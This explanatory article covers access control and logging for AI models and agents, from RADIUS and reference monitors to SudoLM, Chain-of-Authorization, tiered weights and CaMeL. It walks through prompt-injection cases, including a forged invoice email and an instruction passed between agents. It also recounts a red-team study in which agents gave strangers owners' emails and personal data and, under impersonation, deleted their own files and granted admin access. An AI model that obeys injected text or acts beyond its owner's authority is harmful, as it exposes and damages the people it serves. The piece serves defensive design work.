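# Keeping AI model access control and usage logging outside the model

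## What authentication, authorisation and accounting mean for an AI model

Access control for an AI model determines who may use the model and what the model may do for them. Usage logging records those uses and actions. Network engineers divide the same work into three functions, known together as AAA: authentication establishes who is making a request, authorisation determines what that party may do, and accounting records what they used or did. Where an organisation implements these functions matters more for an AI model than for most software, because a model reads text written by strangers and may act on it.

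### The parts of a deployed system

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training and that are used to predict the text that follows an input. The weights are only a file, so a separate program called an inference server, running on a machine with suitable processors, loads them, uses them to process the input and returns the output. The server also splits the text into tokens, the units by which providers usually meter use.

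An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a weather service, a mail account or a command line, so that its text output can cause actions. The agent software connects the model to these tools. It sends text to the inference server, reads the reply and carries out any tool calls in it. A tool call is a structured request for a program or service to act. The agent software runs on a host, a machine with its own operating system, files and network connection. Often the host is the user's own computer and the inference server is in a provider's data centre.

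Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace one request through agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines. A user writes a message asking for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. A front end checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts. The agent software then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, stored notes such as the user's location, the session history and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the inference server. The model's reply contains a call to the weather tool. The agent software runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model, which then writes a call to create the file. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the number of steps reaches a fixed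 maximum. The user receives the final message but may never see the intermediate ones.

A designer could place a check at any point on this path, though the points differ in what there is to check.

| Point on the path | Identity | Permission | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | The sender's account | Whether this sender may address the agent | Messages in and out |
| Inference server | The caller's key or account | Which model, and how many tokens | Tokens in and out, text of prompt and reply |
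| Weights | Whatever the prompt text claims | A refusal in the reply | Whatever the model writes about itself |
| Agent software | The session behind the request | Each tool call before it runs | Tool calls, arguments and results |
| Tool or remote service | The credential that comes with the call | One operation on one object | The operation itself |
| Host | The process and its system account | Files, programs, network addresses | File accesses and connections |

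No row covers the whole path. The inference server can count tokens exactly, and the text of a tool call passes through it, but it cannot directly observe whether the spreadsheet was created. The weather service receives a query but not the message that led to it. The weights differ from the other rows because a model receives only text. If the prompt contains "this user is an administrator", the model has no separate channel through which to verify it.

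### From modem pools to models

The three functions come from dial-up networking. *Remote Authentication Dial In User Service (RADIUS)* (Rigney, Willens and colleagues, 2000) specifies a protocol for organisations with many modems in many places and one set of users. A caller dialled in to a network access server, which could connect the caller to the network. The access server sent a request containing its own identifier, the caller's name and the concealed password to a RADIUS server, which held the database of users. If the two servers shared no secret, the RADIUS server discarded the request without replying. Otherwise it looked up the caller's entry, which could require the password and restrict the caller to certain ports. It then returned a rejection, a further challenge, or an acceptance with the settings for the connection.

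*RADIUS Accounting* (Rigney, 2000) specifies that the access server sends a start record when service begins and a stop record when it ends. The stop record can include figures such as elapsed time and the amount of data sent in each direction. The accounting server must not acknowledge a record that it has failed to store, and Rigney recommends that the access server keep sending the record until it receives an acknowledgement. The equipment that supplies the service measures usage, and the caller's own computer is not involved. An AI model that writes its own activity log departs from this arrangement, because the record comes from the same system whose activity it describes.

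*Criteria for Evaluating AAA Protocols for Network Access* (Aboba, Calhoun and colleagues, 2000) gives definitions that are still useful. Authentication is verifying a claimed identity, which is a label both sides already know. The identity can be that of the sender of a single message or of the party at the far end of a channel. Authorisation is determining whether whoever presents a particular credential can be given a particular right. Accounting is collecting information on resource usage for trend analysis, auditing, billing or cost allocation.

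Accounting in this sense records quantities. A RADIUS stop record could hold the minutes and bytes a caller used, but nothing about what the caller did online. For a model that only answers questions, the direct equivalent is a count of text tokens per customer. For agents, accounting must also cover actions, because a hundred tokens may contain a polite reply or a command that deletes a directory, and the bill would be the same for both.

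The network tradition does not require all three functions to be combined. *Criteria for Evaluating NAS Protocols* (Beadles and Mitton, 2001) allows accounting to use a different protocol from authentication and authorisation. *Generic AAA Architecture* (de Laat, 2000) proposes a general-purpose AAA server with separate modules for whatever a given application needs. An AI model could in principle be one of those applications.

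*AAA Authorization Framework* (Vollbrecht, Calhoun and colleagues, 2000) splits authorisation between two components. The policy decision point works out whether the rules allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or stops it. Any machine with the rules and the relevant facts can make the decision, but enforcement has to happen on the path of the request, which in this framework usually means on the equipment that provides the service.

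Their framework allows several routes between user, decision server and service. In dial-up, the user contacts the service equipment, which queries the decision server and acts on the answer. Agent software that queries a policy server before each tool call works the same way. Alternatively, the user contacts the decision server, which then sets up the service on the user's behalf. A checkpoint that forwards only approved requests to a model is similar. In a third route, the user collects a time-limited ticket from the decision server and gives it to the service equipment. Today's access tokens, credentials that grant stated rights for a limited time, are such tickets. Vollbrecht and colleagues warn that a third party who intercepts a ticket can obtain the service fraudulently. They also warn that a server which arranges service for someone else must protect the link between the approval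 and the service, or the wrong party may receive the service.

### Access to the model and access through the model

With dial-up, the access server only had to control the user's connection. Access control for an agent has to cover both a person's requests to the model (access to the model) and the agent's requests to other systems on that person's behalf (access through the model). A valid key at the inference server establishes who pays for the tokens, but not whether the agent may open that person's mailbox, let alone a colleague's.

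Pirch and colleagues demonstrated the consequences of confusing authentication with authorisation. They attacked four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and in every one a person with permission to message the agent could extract the contents of another user's session. The attacker had passed authentication, but nothing checked what the agent could fetch for that sender. The main tests used a single open-weight model and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. When the team repeated the tests on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, this attack did not succeed within their token budget. A model's resistance to an attack has some value, but it does not replace a rule that forbids the access, and IronClaw still had no such rule.

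More than two parties can be involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool or service. In a well-formed chain, no party passes on more authority than it has. The paper analyses the moment of the tool call, because that is when a plan in text becomes an effect on another system, and when identity, permission and policy have to be considered together. The service that receives the call needs to determine whose authority the call carries and for what task, and a working credential alone does not establish either.

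*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that an AI's "identity" can refer to: the trained weights, which are identical in every copy; the configured agent, with its instructions and tool grants; the process running on a particular machine at a particular time; and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. For example, a certificate for a running process shows which program is connecting, but not what it will do next. According to figures the paper cites, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings by which programs identify themselves to a service. If ten agents share one key, a service that identifies callers by key alone logs them as a single caller, so nobody can tell from its log which agent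 did what.

Access through the model is further complicated because the systems an agent reads also feed text into the model. A mailbox needs protection, for example, but anyone can send a message to it. Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it in order to change what the model does, such as an email containing an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. It can work because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably separate them, according to Pirch and colleagues. Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as a way around authorisation. The email's sender has no rights over the invoices, but if the attack works, the model uses the user's rights to forward them.

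In 1988 Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. The mail assistant that forwards the invoices is a confused deputy. Its credential is genuine, so every login succeeds and the mail server accepts its requests.

### What a check has to satisfy

Designers of shared computers faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when users who did not trust each other ran programs on the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor. This component stands between active parties, such as users and programs, and objects, such as files, and checks each attempted access against the rules. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely.

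Pirch and colleagues apply the idea to agents by comparing the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the tools to system calls, and the agent software to the kernel, the core program that controls access to everything else. An operating system enforces its boundaries at a level below the user's programs. In many current agents, they observe, the model, tool execution, memory and file access all share one trust domain (a set of machines and keys under one control), and some of the security policy is written in the prompt.

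A model's weights cannot serve as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. A script started by a tool can open files without calling the model again, so the model cannot check every access. Anyone who can get text into the prompt can try to change the model's behaviour. Nobody can analyse billions of weights the way a reviewer analyses a short program. A trained refusal can still be useful as an extra barrier.

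Agent software could meet the requirements but often doesn't. In three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, an attacker who could only send messages gained write access to the log files that went beyond appending. The exception was Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Small size makes verification feasible but guarantees little by itself, since seven of the fifteen attacks that applied to Nanobot still succeeded.

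In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) state the demand for constant invocation as a general principle called complete mediation, which requires a check of authority for every access to every object. For an agent, this means a check at each tool call instead of one broad grant at the start of the session. They also define least privilege, which limits a program or user to the rights its task requires. In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a weather tool does not need to read private email.

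Each principle depends on the other. If a spreadsheet tool is allowed to run any command on the machine, checking every call it makes does little, because every call will pass. Somebody has to write narrower rules, and Pirch and colleagues expect the same problem as on mobile phones, where people tire of permission prompts and approve too much.

### Trusted infrastructure and the four places

Security engineers call a component trusted when the security of other parts depends on it. A component can be trusted in this sense without being trustworthy. Bills for dial-up service depended on accounting records, and Vollbrecht and colleagues mention a well-known attack on RADIUS in which intermediate machines altered the session time as the record passed through. Every party that used the record was trusting those machines in this sense, whatever it thought of their operators. Vollbrecht and colleagues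 write that trust is "a business issue as well as a protocol issue". Contracts, shared secrets and certificates have to exist before the first request arrives.

OpenClaw is a more recent example. Its developers define a formal threat model and provide a security audit feature. Pirch and colleagues found that the feature detects calls to eval, a command that executes text as code, only when the parentheses are on the same line as eval, and misses every other valid way of writing the call. A user who installs an extension because the audit found nothing is therefore trusting a check that can miss these calls.

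Authentication, authorisation and accounting for an AI model can be handled in four places, and the choice largely determines whom one has to trust. Training the model to perform them means relying on the developer's training to hold against anyone who can get text into the model's input, and on the model's own account of what it did. Having the agent software perform them means trusting whoever wrote and configured that software and whoever controls the host. A gateway, which is a service in a separate trust domain that requests must pass through, requires trust in its operator and some assurance that no other route exists. The fourth option involves outside parties, through witnesses and attestation. Witnesses store or sign a short fingerprint of the log so that its keeper cannot rewrite it undetected, and they must be trusted not to collude with the keeper. Attestation is a signed statement,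 rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running, and it requires trust in the company that made the chip.

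## The case for training access control into the model, and how models do when tested

Some of what an organisation may want to restrict exists only in a model's weights. A hospital can set permissions on patient records in a database, but not on what a model learned from medical texts in training, because that knowledge is in the same weights the model uses to answer everything else. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers two ways around this and rejects both. A developer could train one model for the public and another for qualified users, but each would need its own training and maintenance. A filter could screen the replies of a single model, but that model would have no information about the user's permissions and might mix public and restricted knowledge in one reply. The filter would then withhold many answers that the model could have given from public knowledge alone.

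The argument is stronger still for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users run these models on their own machines, so no request has to pass through a gateway. They can also change the agent software, so any restriction has to be in the weights themselves. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) says developers must now choose between suppressing a dangerous capability before release and keeping the weights private while selling access to the model as a service. Suppression takes the capability away from everyone, and a determined attacker may be able to undo it.

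Some permissions also depend on what a request means. An employee may be allowed to email a supplier but not to tell the supplier what a rival has bid. A rule that checks only recipients would allow both emails, so a person or a program has to read them. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters outside the model are too rigid for such cases and that the model should work out what a user is allowed to access before it answers. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a gateway but partly concedes the point, since the gateway checks roles and arguments and does not judge content. This is a good argument for having a language model read the request, but a weaker one for using the agent's own model, because a second model outside the agent could read it too.

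### SudoLM: a key in the prompt

SudoLM gives authorised users a secret key. Liu and colleagues make the key from ten random tokens in the model's vocabulary, so nobody would type it by chance. An authorised request includes the key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The idea comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to change its behaviour whenever a hidden trigger appears, but in SudoLM the model's owner plants the trigger.

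The training data pair each question with a detailed answer and a refusal. For a question about restricted knowledge, the detailed answer is the preferred reply if the key is present, and the refusal is preferred if it is absent. For a question about public knowledge the detailed answer is always preferred. Liu and colleagues then use direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. For a restricted question x that comes with the key k, training minimises

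L = −log σ( β · [ log( f(y₊ | k, x) / f₀(y₊ | k, x) ) − log( f(y₋ | k, x) / f₀(y₋ | k, x) ) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred reply, y₋ is the rejected one, f is the model being trained, and f₀ is a frozen copy made before this training. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours y₊ over y₋ more strongly than the frozen copy does. The model learns a statistical association between a string and a kind of answer, and no step compares the key with a stored original, as a login system would.

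Liu and colleagues tested this on two sizes of Llama 2 and on Llama 3 8B, all open-weight models from Meta. One test restricted medical knowledge, using about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, a fifth of them held back for testing, and 1,000 unrelated questions generated by GPT-4. The other test used 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. The models first memorised all the answers and then learned to protect a tenth of them. Because the authors are invented, the models could not have learned the answers anywhere else.

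In the medical test, the models answered or refused as they should at least 99.7% of the time. General ability fell only slightly, with Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, going from 65.2 to 63.9 with the key. The models did worse on questions about fictional authors. Their accuracy ranged from 94.75% to 98.13%, but a model that answers every question would score 90.91%, because most of the questions are public. The published precision and recall imply that, without the key, Llama 3 answered about 43 of 400 protected questions, the smaller Llama 2 about 69, and the larger Llama 2 only about 5.

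Liu and colleagues also tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length. They report that the models refused every protected question, which is hard to reconcile with the counts above. Random guessing is the least promising attack, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands allow more than 10⁴⁰ combinations. An attacker would do better to steal the key or look for a prompt that produces the answer without it, but Liu and colleagues tested neither approach.

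Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SudoLM's key is fixed, can leak and distinguishes only two levels of access. All authorised users share the key, so SudoLM can check that someone has it but can't identify them; in network access control terms, it authorises a class of users without authenticating anyone.

### Chain-of-Authorization: a written judgement before the answer

Chain-of-Authorization uses permission labels instead of a secret. Software outside the model writes the user's and each tool's labels into the system prompt and attaches a label to each retrieved document. The model then writes a short judgement in a fixed order, listing the permissions the request needs, then those the user has, and then whether they match, before it answers or refuses. If a user asks to send a message, for example, the model might note that the messaging tool needs write permission, that the user has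 only read permission, and that the two do not match.

Li and colleagues write the process as P(T, Y | X) = P(T | X) · P(Y | X, T), where X is the labelled input, T is the written judgement and Y is the reply. The second factor matters most because it makes the reply depend on the judgement as well as the request.

The training examples cover three situations. In matched examples, the user's labels cover everything the request needs, and the model learns to answer. In public examples, the user has no internal permissions, and the model learns to refuse. Mismatched examples are harder because the user has a permission, but for something else, such as chemistry when the question is about biology. A model that only checks whether some label is present would get these wrong.

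Li and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five datasets covering hazardous science, general knowledge in 57 subjects, phone commands, and two sets of reading questions in which each document's title served as its label. When users had the right permissions, the models chose phone commands correctly 94.5% to 96.1% of the time, within a point of models given ordinary training on the same data. The gap was larger on the other datasets, with accuracy up to 10.3 points lower on general knowledge. When users lacked permission, the models refused nearly every request.

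The attack tests used the hazardous-science questions and included hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions), persuasive rewrites by GPT-4o, and an automated method that revises a prompt until it works. For Llama and Mistral, no more than 0.27% of attempts succeeded in any condition. Qwen, the smallest model, did as well on mismatched requests, but it let through 6.5% of public requests (those from users with no permissions) without any attack, and 9.1% when the prompt set rules for the reply's style. Refusing users with no permissions would seem to be the easiest rule to learn, so this result suggests that training does not guarantee refusal the way a line of code does.

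Li and colleagues counted any reply containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal and any other reply as a successful attack. This method would count a wrong answer without an apology as a successful attack, and an apology followed by the restricted fact as a refusal.

The comparisons with other methods are weaker evidence than they appear. The baseline called an external gateway uses a small text classifier to guess a question's subject, which has little in common with a service that checks an authenticated user's tool calls against written rules. The version of SudoLM that Li and colleagues trained let through 78.6% to 100% of mismatched requests without any attack, but it answered only 24% to 35% of the science questions correctly when the user was authorised. Guessing would score 25% on four-option questions, so this version had hardly learned the task, and its failure is poor evidence about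 the original SudoLM.

In another experiment Li and colleagues inserted false statements into the written judgement, for example that a permitted user's labels did not match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%, so the judgement evidently controls the answer. Inserting a false "match" might therefore unlock an answer, though the paper reports no test of this. Anyone running the model on their own machine can insert such text.

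The labels are not secret, but knowing that a label called "biology" exists doesn't help a user as long as only trusted software can put it in the system prompt. The method relies on that software, outside the model, to authenticate the user. None of the attacks was designed to forge a label. Giving a user an existing label only changes the prompt, but a new category of document would probably require more training, because Li and colleagues add each label to the model's vocabulary and train on it.

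### Tiered weights: a key that rearranges the model

El Feghali and colleagues move the key out of the prompt. In their "tiered language model", the key is a list of swaps between positions in the weights. The published model runs as an ordinary model without the key. An authorised user applies the swaps, which rearrange about 5% of the parameters (the individual weights) without changing their values, and obtains a model with further abilities. The swaps exchange attention heads (the components that relate words in a text to one another) and single neurons between different layers.

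Rearranging the parts of an ordinary trained model breaks it, so both arrangements have to be trained from the start. In the first stage, the model trains on public text in both the public and the keyed arrangement. Training in the keyed arrangement updates all the parameters, while training in the public arrangement updates only the 95% that don't move. The model therefore learns to rely on that 95% when it is in the public arrangement.

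In the second stage, El Feghali and colleagues freeze the other 95% and train the movable part on private data, in the keyed arrangement. The objective is

L = L_private + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

The first term rewards good predictions on the private data. The second penalises any change in how the public arrangement behaves. This second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities differs from another.

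The team trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters. After training on Spanish text, the larger model improved at Spanish only in the keyed arrangement. After it was trained to follow instructions, its keyed arrangement won more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, against about 15% for the public arrangement. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, recalling all of them with the key and none without it.

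Training takes little extra computation. Using the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20 adds about 5% to the computation, and the small model needed roughly 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on public text. The key for the 650-million-parameter model takes up less than 13 kilobytes. A version with three nested keys also worked at the smaller scale. Its restricted abilities were German, Turkish and Spanish, and each higher key also unlocked what the lower ones did.

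El Feghali and colleagues then attacked the model with full access to its weights. They trained the public arrangement on half the biographies and asked about the other half, and it recalled none of those even after 100 passes through the data. When they applied only part of the correct key, recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key was in place. In a third attack, they tried to identify the movable parameters by their size and had moderate success (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 54%), but knowing which parameters move does not reveal how to rearrange them.

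These results are encouraging for stored facts, though El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security and did not try a structured search for the key. An attacker who wants a skill could instead train the published model on fresh examples of it, and the experiments do not measure whether the hidden ability would speed up that training. The largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and the experiments use harmless proxies such as Spanish in place of dangerous capabilities.

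A leaked key would be hard to contain. The developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone with the key can save the rearranged model and pass it on. People also run the model on their own machines, so the developer has no record of its use. Tiered weights can therefore control access to a capability, but they cannot identify individual users or track what those users do.

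### Why a secret in the prompt is weaker

The model processes a key in the prompt like any other text and can repeat it in a reply. An attacker may therefore not need to guess SudoLM's key if some request will make the model reveal it. The safety of any secret in the prompt depends on how well the model resists such requests.

Protecting the key would not be enough, because the restricted behaviour can be reached without it. The key makes a detailed answer more likely, but the knowledge is in the weights either way, and other inputs or further training may bring it out. El Feghali and colleagues cite earlier experiments on password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. In those experiments, a few demonstrations were enough to recover the locked abilities.

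With tiered weights, the program that loads the model applies the key before any text arrives, so the model never receives the key as input and no prompt can extract it. Kodathala's design likewise keeps passwords and API keys off the machine that runs the agent and adds them to a call only after approving it. A hostile email may still trick a mail assistant into sending something, but the assistant cannot reveal a mailbox password it never received. Stopping the assistant then ends the attacker's access, whereas a stolen password works from anywhere until someone changes it.

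### General-purpose models as gatekeepers

Most deployed agents have none of this machinery. Their developers write the rules in the prompt and rely on a general-purpose model to follow them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what can happen as a result. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that ran on OpenClaw, with email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Some of the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agent had an owner, and most of the researchers were strangers to the agent.

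A researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash asked it for a list of recent emails, complaining of a lost message and claiming to be running out of time. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's email. When the same person asked for the email that contained the number, Jarvis sent the whole email, including the number, bank details and medical information.

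That second case counts against the argument from meaning. A language model should be better than a fixed rule at recognising sensitive information in a message, and Jarvis did recognise such information when the request named it. But a cruder rule that strangers may not read the owner's mail would have prevented both disclosures without requiring any understanding of the contents.

The researchers also changed a display name on the chat server to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the attacker had already aroused suspicion, Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the display name. The impostor then got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files and give administrative access to someone else. The user ID was adequate for authentication, but whether Ash checked it depended on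 the conversation.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how often they occur. They also went against OpenClaw's own security advice not to expose an agent to several users, so the study describes a badly configured system. That configuration is not unusual, though, and some of the attacks failed.

Kodathala turned incidents from this study into a test of 15 models. Each of the eight scenarios gave the model access to dangerous tools, and two hid the attack in retrieved documents. Kodathala ran every scenario five times with different randomness settings and counted a failure if the model made the dangerous call even once.

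| Scenarios refused | Models |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 (100%) | Fable 5 |
| 6 of 8 (75%) | Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.2, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiniMax M3 |
| 5 of 8 (62%) | GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.6, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| 4 of 8 (50%) | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| 3 of 8 (38%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 1 of 4 (partial test) | Qwen3 Max |

Price did not predict safety. Opus 4.8 cost about 20 times as much per case as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest model, and refused only one more scenario. A separate classifier that looks for harmful content flagged four of the eight attacks. It missed the others because they were worded as ordinary requests, and the harm depended on who was asking.

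The scoring is strict enough that a model that made the dangerous call in one run out of five on average would fail the scenario about two times in three. There are only eight scenarios, so the difference between 50% and 62% is one scenario. Kodathala also designed the gateway that the paper recommends, though the raw transcripts are public and others can check them.

Other results in the same paper are milder. When Kodathala recreated the original case studies for six models, the models made six dangerous calls out of a possible 42 in the seven studies that concerned authorisation. In another test, an instruction to send data to an outsider was buried in a log of up to about 48,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini refused at every length, two models complied at every length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was short but complied at every longer length. A model's behaviour in short tests may therefore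 be a poor predictor of its behaviour late in a long session.

### How well current models resist prompt injection

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly, and developers now publish figures for it in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 shows that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. How safe a model looks can therefore depend heavily on what it is connected to and how many times an attacker can try.

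By July the figures were much lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

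Gray Swan, a security company, now publishes independent figures in a public tracker of such tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newest models did best and open-weight models generally did worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives another result from the tracker. The table lists these beside the figures from Anthropic's card, but the two sets may not come from identical tests.

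| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

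*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which reaches an agent through a web page or an email. Part of the general improvement in robustness comes from training against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find attacks so that developers can fix the weaknesses before release, and reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests.

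Even the lowest of these rates is high for an access control. If an assistant read 10,000 hostile emails and the 0.2% rate held, about 20 of them would succeed, and an attacker can send that many emails cheaply. The high rates for open-weight models also weaken the case for training, because no gateway is available for those models.

Access control also requires more than resistance to injection. The stranger who obtained 124 email records from Ash did so by asking for them, so a model could ignore every instruction hidden in a document and still hand over the owner's mail.

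### A test that would decide between them

Kodathala tested general-purpose models not trained for authorisation, so the low scores do not refute SudoLM, Chain-of-Authorization or tiered weights. But those methods have not faced comparable attacks. Li and colleagues' only test with tools used a fixed set of phone commands, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

A fair test would compare three versions of one current model that is good at agent work: one with Chain-of-Authorization training, one without it, and one without it but behind a policy check on a separate machine. All three would face Kodathala's scenarios, and a system that had authenticated the user would supply the user's permissions. The attackers would know which method they faced and could try to forge labels or insert a false judgement. Some permissions would change after training. Running each scenario hundreds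 of times would give a failure rate instead of a worst case, and the results would include legitimate tasks that each version wrongly refused.

The scenarios would also have to include requests like the email about a rival's bid, where the tool and recipient are permitted but the content is not. A rule about recipients cannot catch these, so training ought to show an advantage here. If the trained copy did better on these requests but let through more forbidden calls in the other scenarios, it would make sense to train the model and keep the policy check.

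## The case for enforcing access in the agent's own software

The agent software is an obvious place to run a policy check because it already handles every tool call the model writes. It holds the user's request, the session history and the result of each earlier call, so it can track where a piece of text came from. A bank, by contrast, receives only an account number and an amount, and cannot tell whether the number came from the user or from an email. The agent software can also stop a call before anything leaves the machine.

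Surapani and colleagues describe the decision at a tool call as drawing on two records. One traces authority from the user through the organisation and the agent to the tool, and the other traces information from its source to its destination. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and because strangers can put text in it. With only the first record, a mail assistant could forward the invoices because the user is allowed to. The second would show that the instruction came from a stranger.

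### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the design. CaMeL gives a language model two roles. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, but never reads the emails or web pages that the program will fetch. A quarantined model reads those and extracts facts, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results.

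Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's latest invoice, and a fraudster has sent an email in the plumber's name with a new bank account. The privileged model might write this program:

```
invoice = search_email("latest invoice from the plumber")
account = quarantined_model("find the account number", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("find the amount due", invoice)
send_money(recipient = account, amount = amount)
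```

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards anything and the model that reads the email cannot add one. The new account number is more dangerous because the program takes an account number from the email. The quarantined model returns the fraudster's number, and the interpreter stores it under "account".

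CaMeL deals with this through labels. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels and then allows or denies it. For payments, Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule of this kind as

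AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) )

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a tainted value derives from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. The fraudster's account number came from an email, so the rule blocks the payment, however convincing the email was.

The same rule would also stop a legitimate invoice. A more practical rule would take the recipient from the user's saved payees and accept an amount from the email up to some limit. Someone has to decide which sources to accept for every argument of every tool. An example rule for sending email in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such agents, makes nearly the opposite choice. It requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient address from an untrusted message. A payment rule that accepted recipients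 this way would allow the fraud.

The formal study also shows why adding labels to an ordinary agent is not enough. Once a single model has read the fraudulent email, anything it writes afterwards might depend on that email. Every argument would then carry the untrusted label, and a rule that requires trusted arguments would block every call. The labels are useful in CaMeL because the privileged model has not read the email.

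### Where CaMeL falls short

CaMeL applies its rules to each call as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that may cut a computer off from the network only after someone approves. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only at the last call, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every step the program could take, and checks it before any tool runs. If CaMeLoT finds a forbidden path, it sends a description of the path to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, such as the agent closing every ticket it opens. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject some safe programs.

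A more serious gap opens when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator that received the user's request, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their programs. But the orchestrator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the entire message as its user's words. The notification agent's privileged model then wrote a program that also emailed the details to the outside address.

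The experiment used no rules on individual calls, but a rule about recipients would probably also have missed the attack, because the notification agent would have labelled the address as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that a privileged model reads only the instructions. With separate channels, the agents completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

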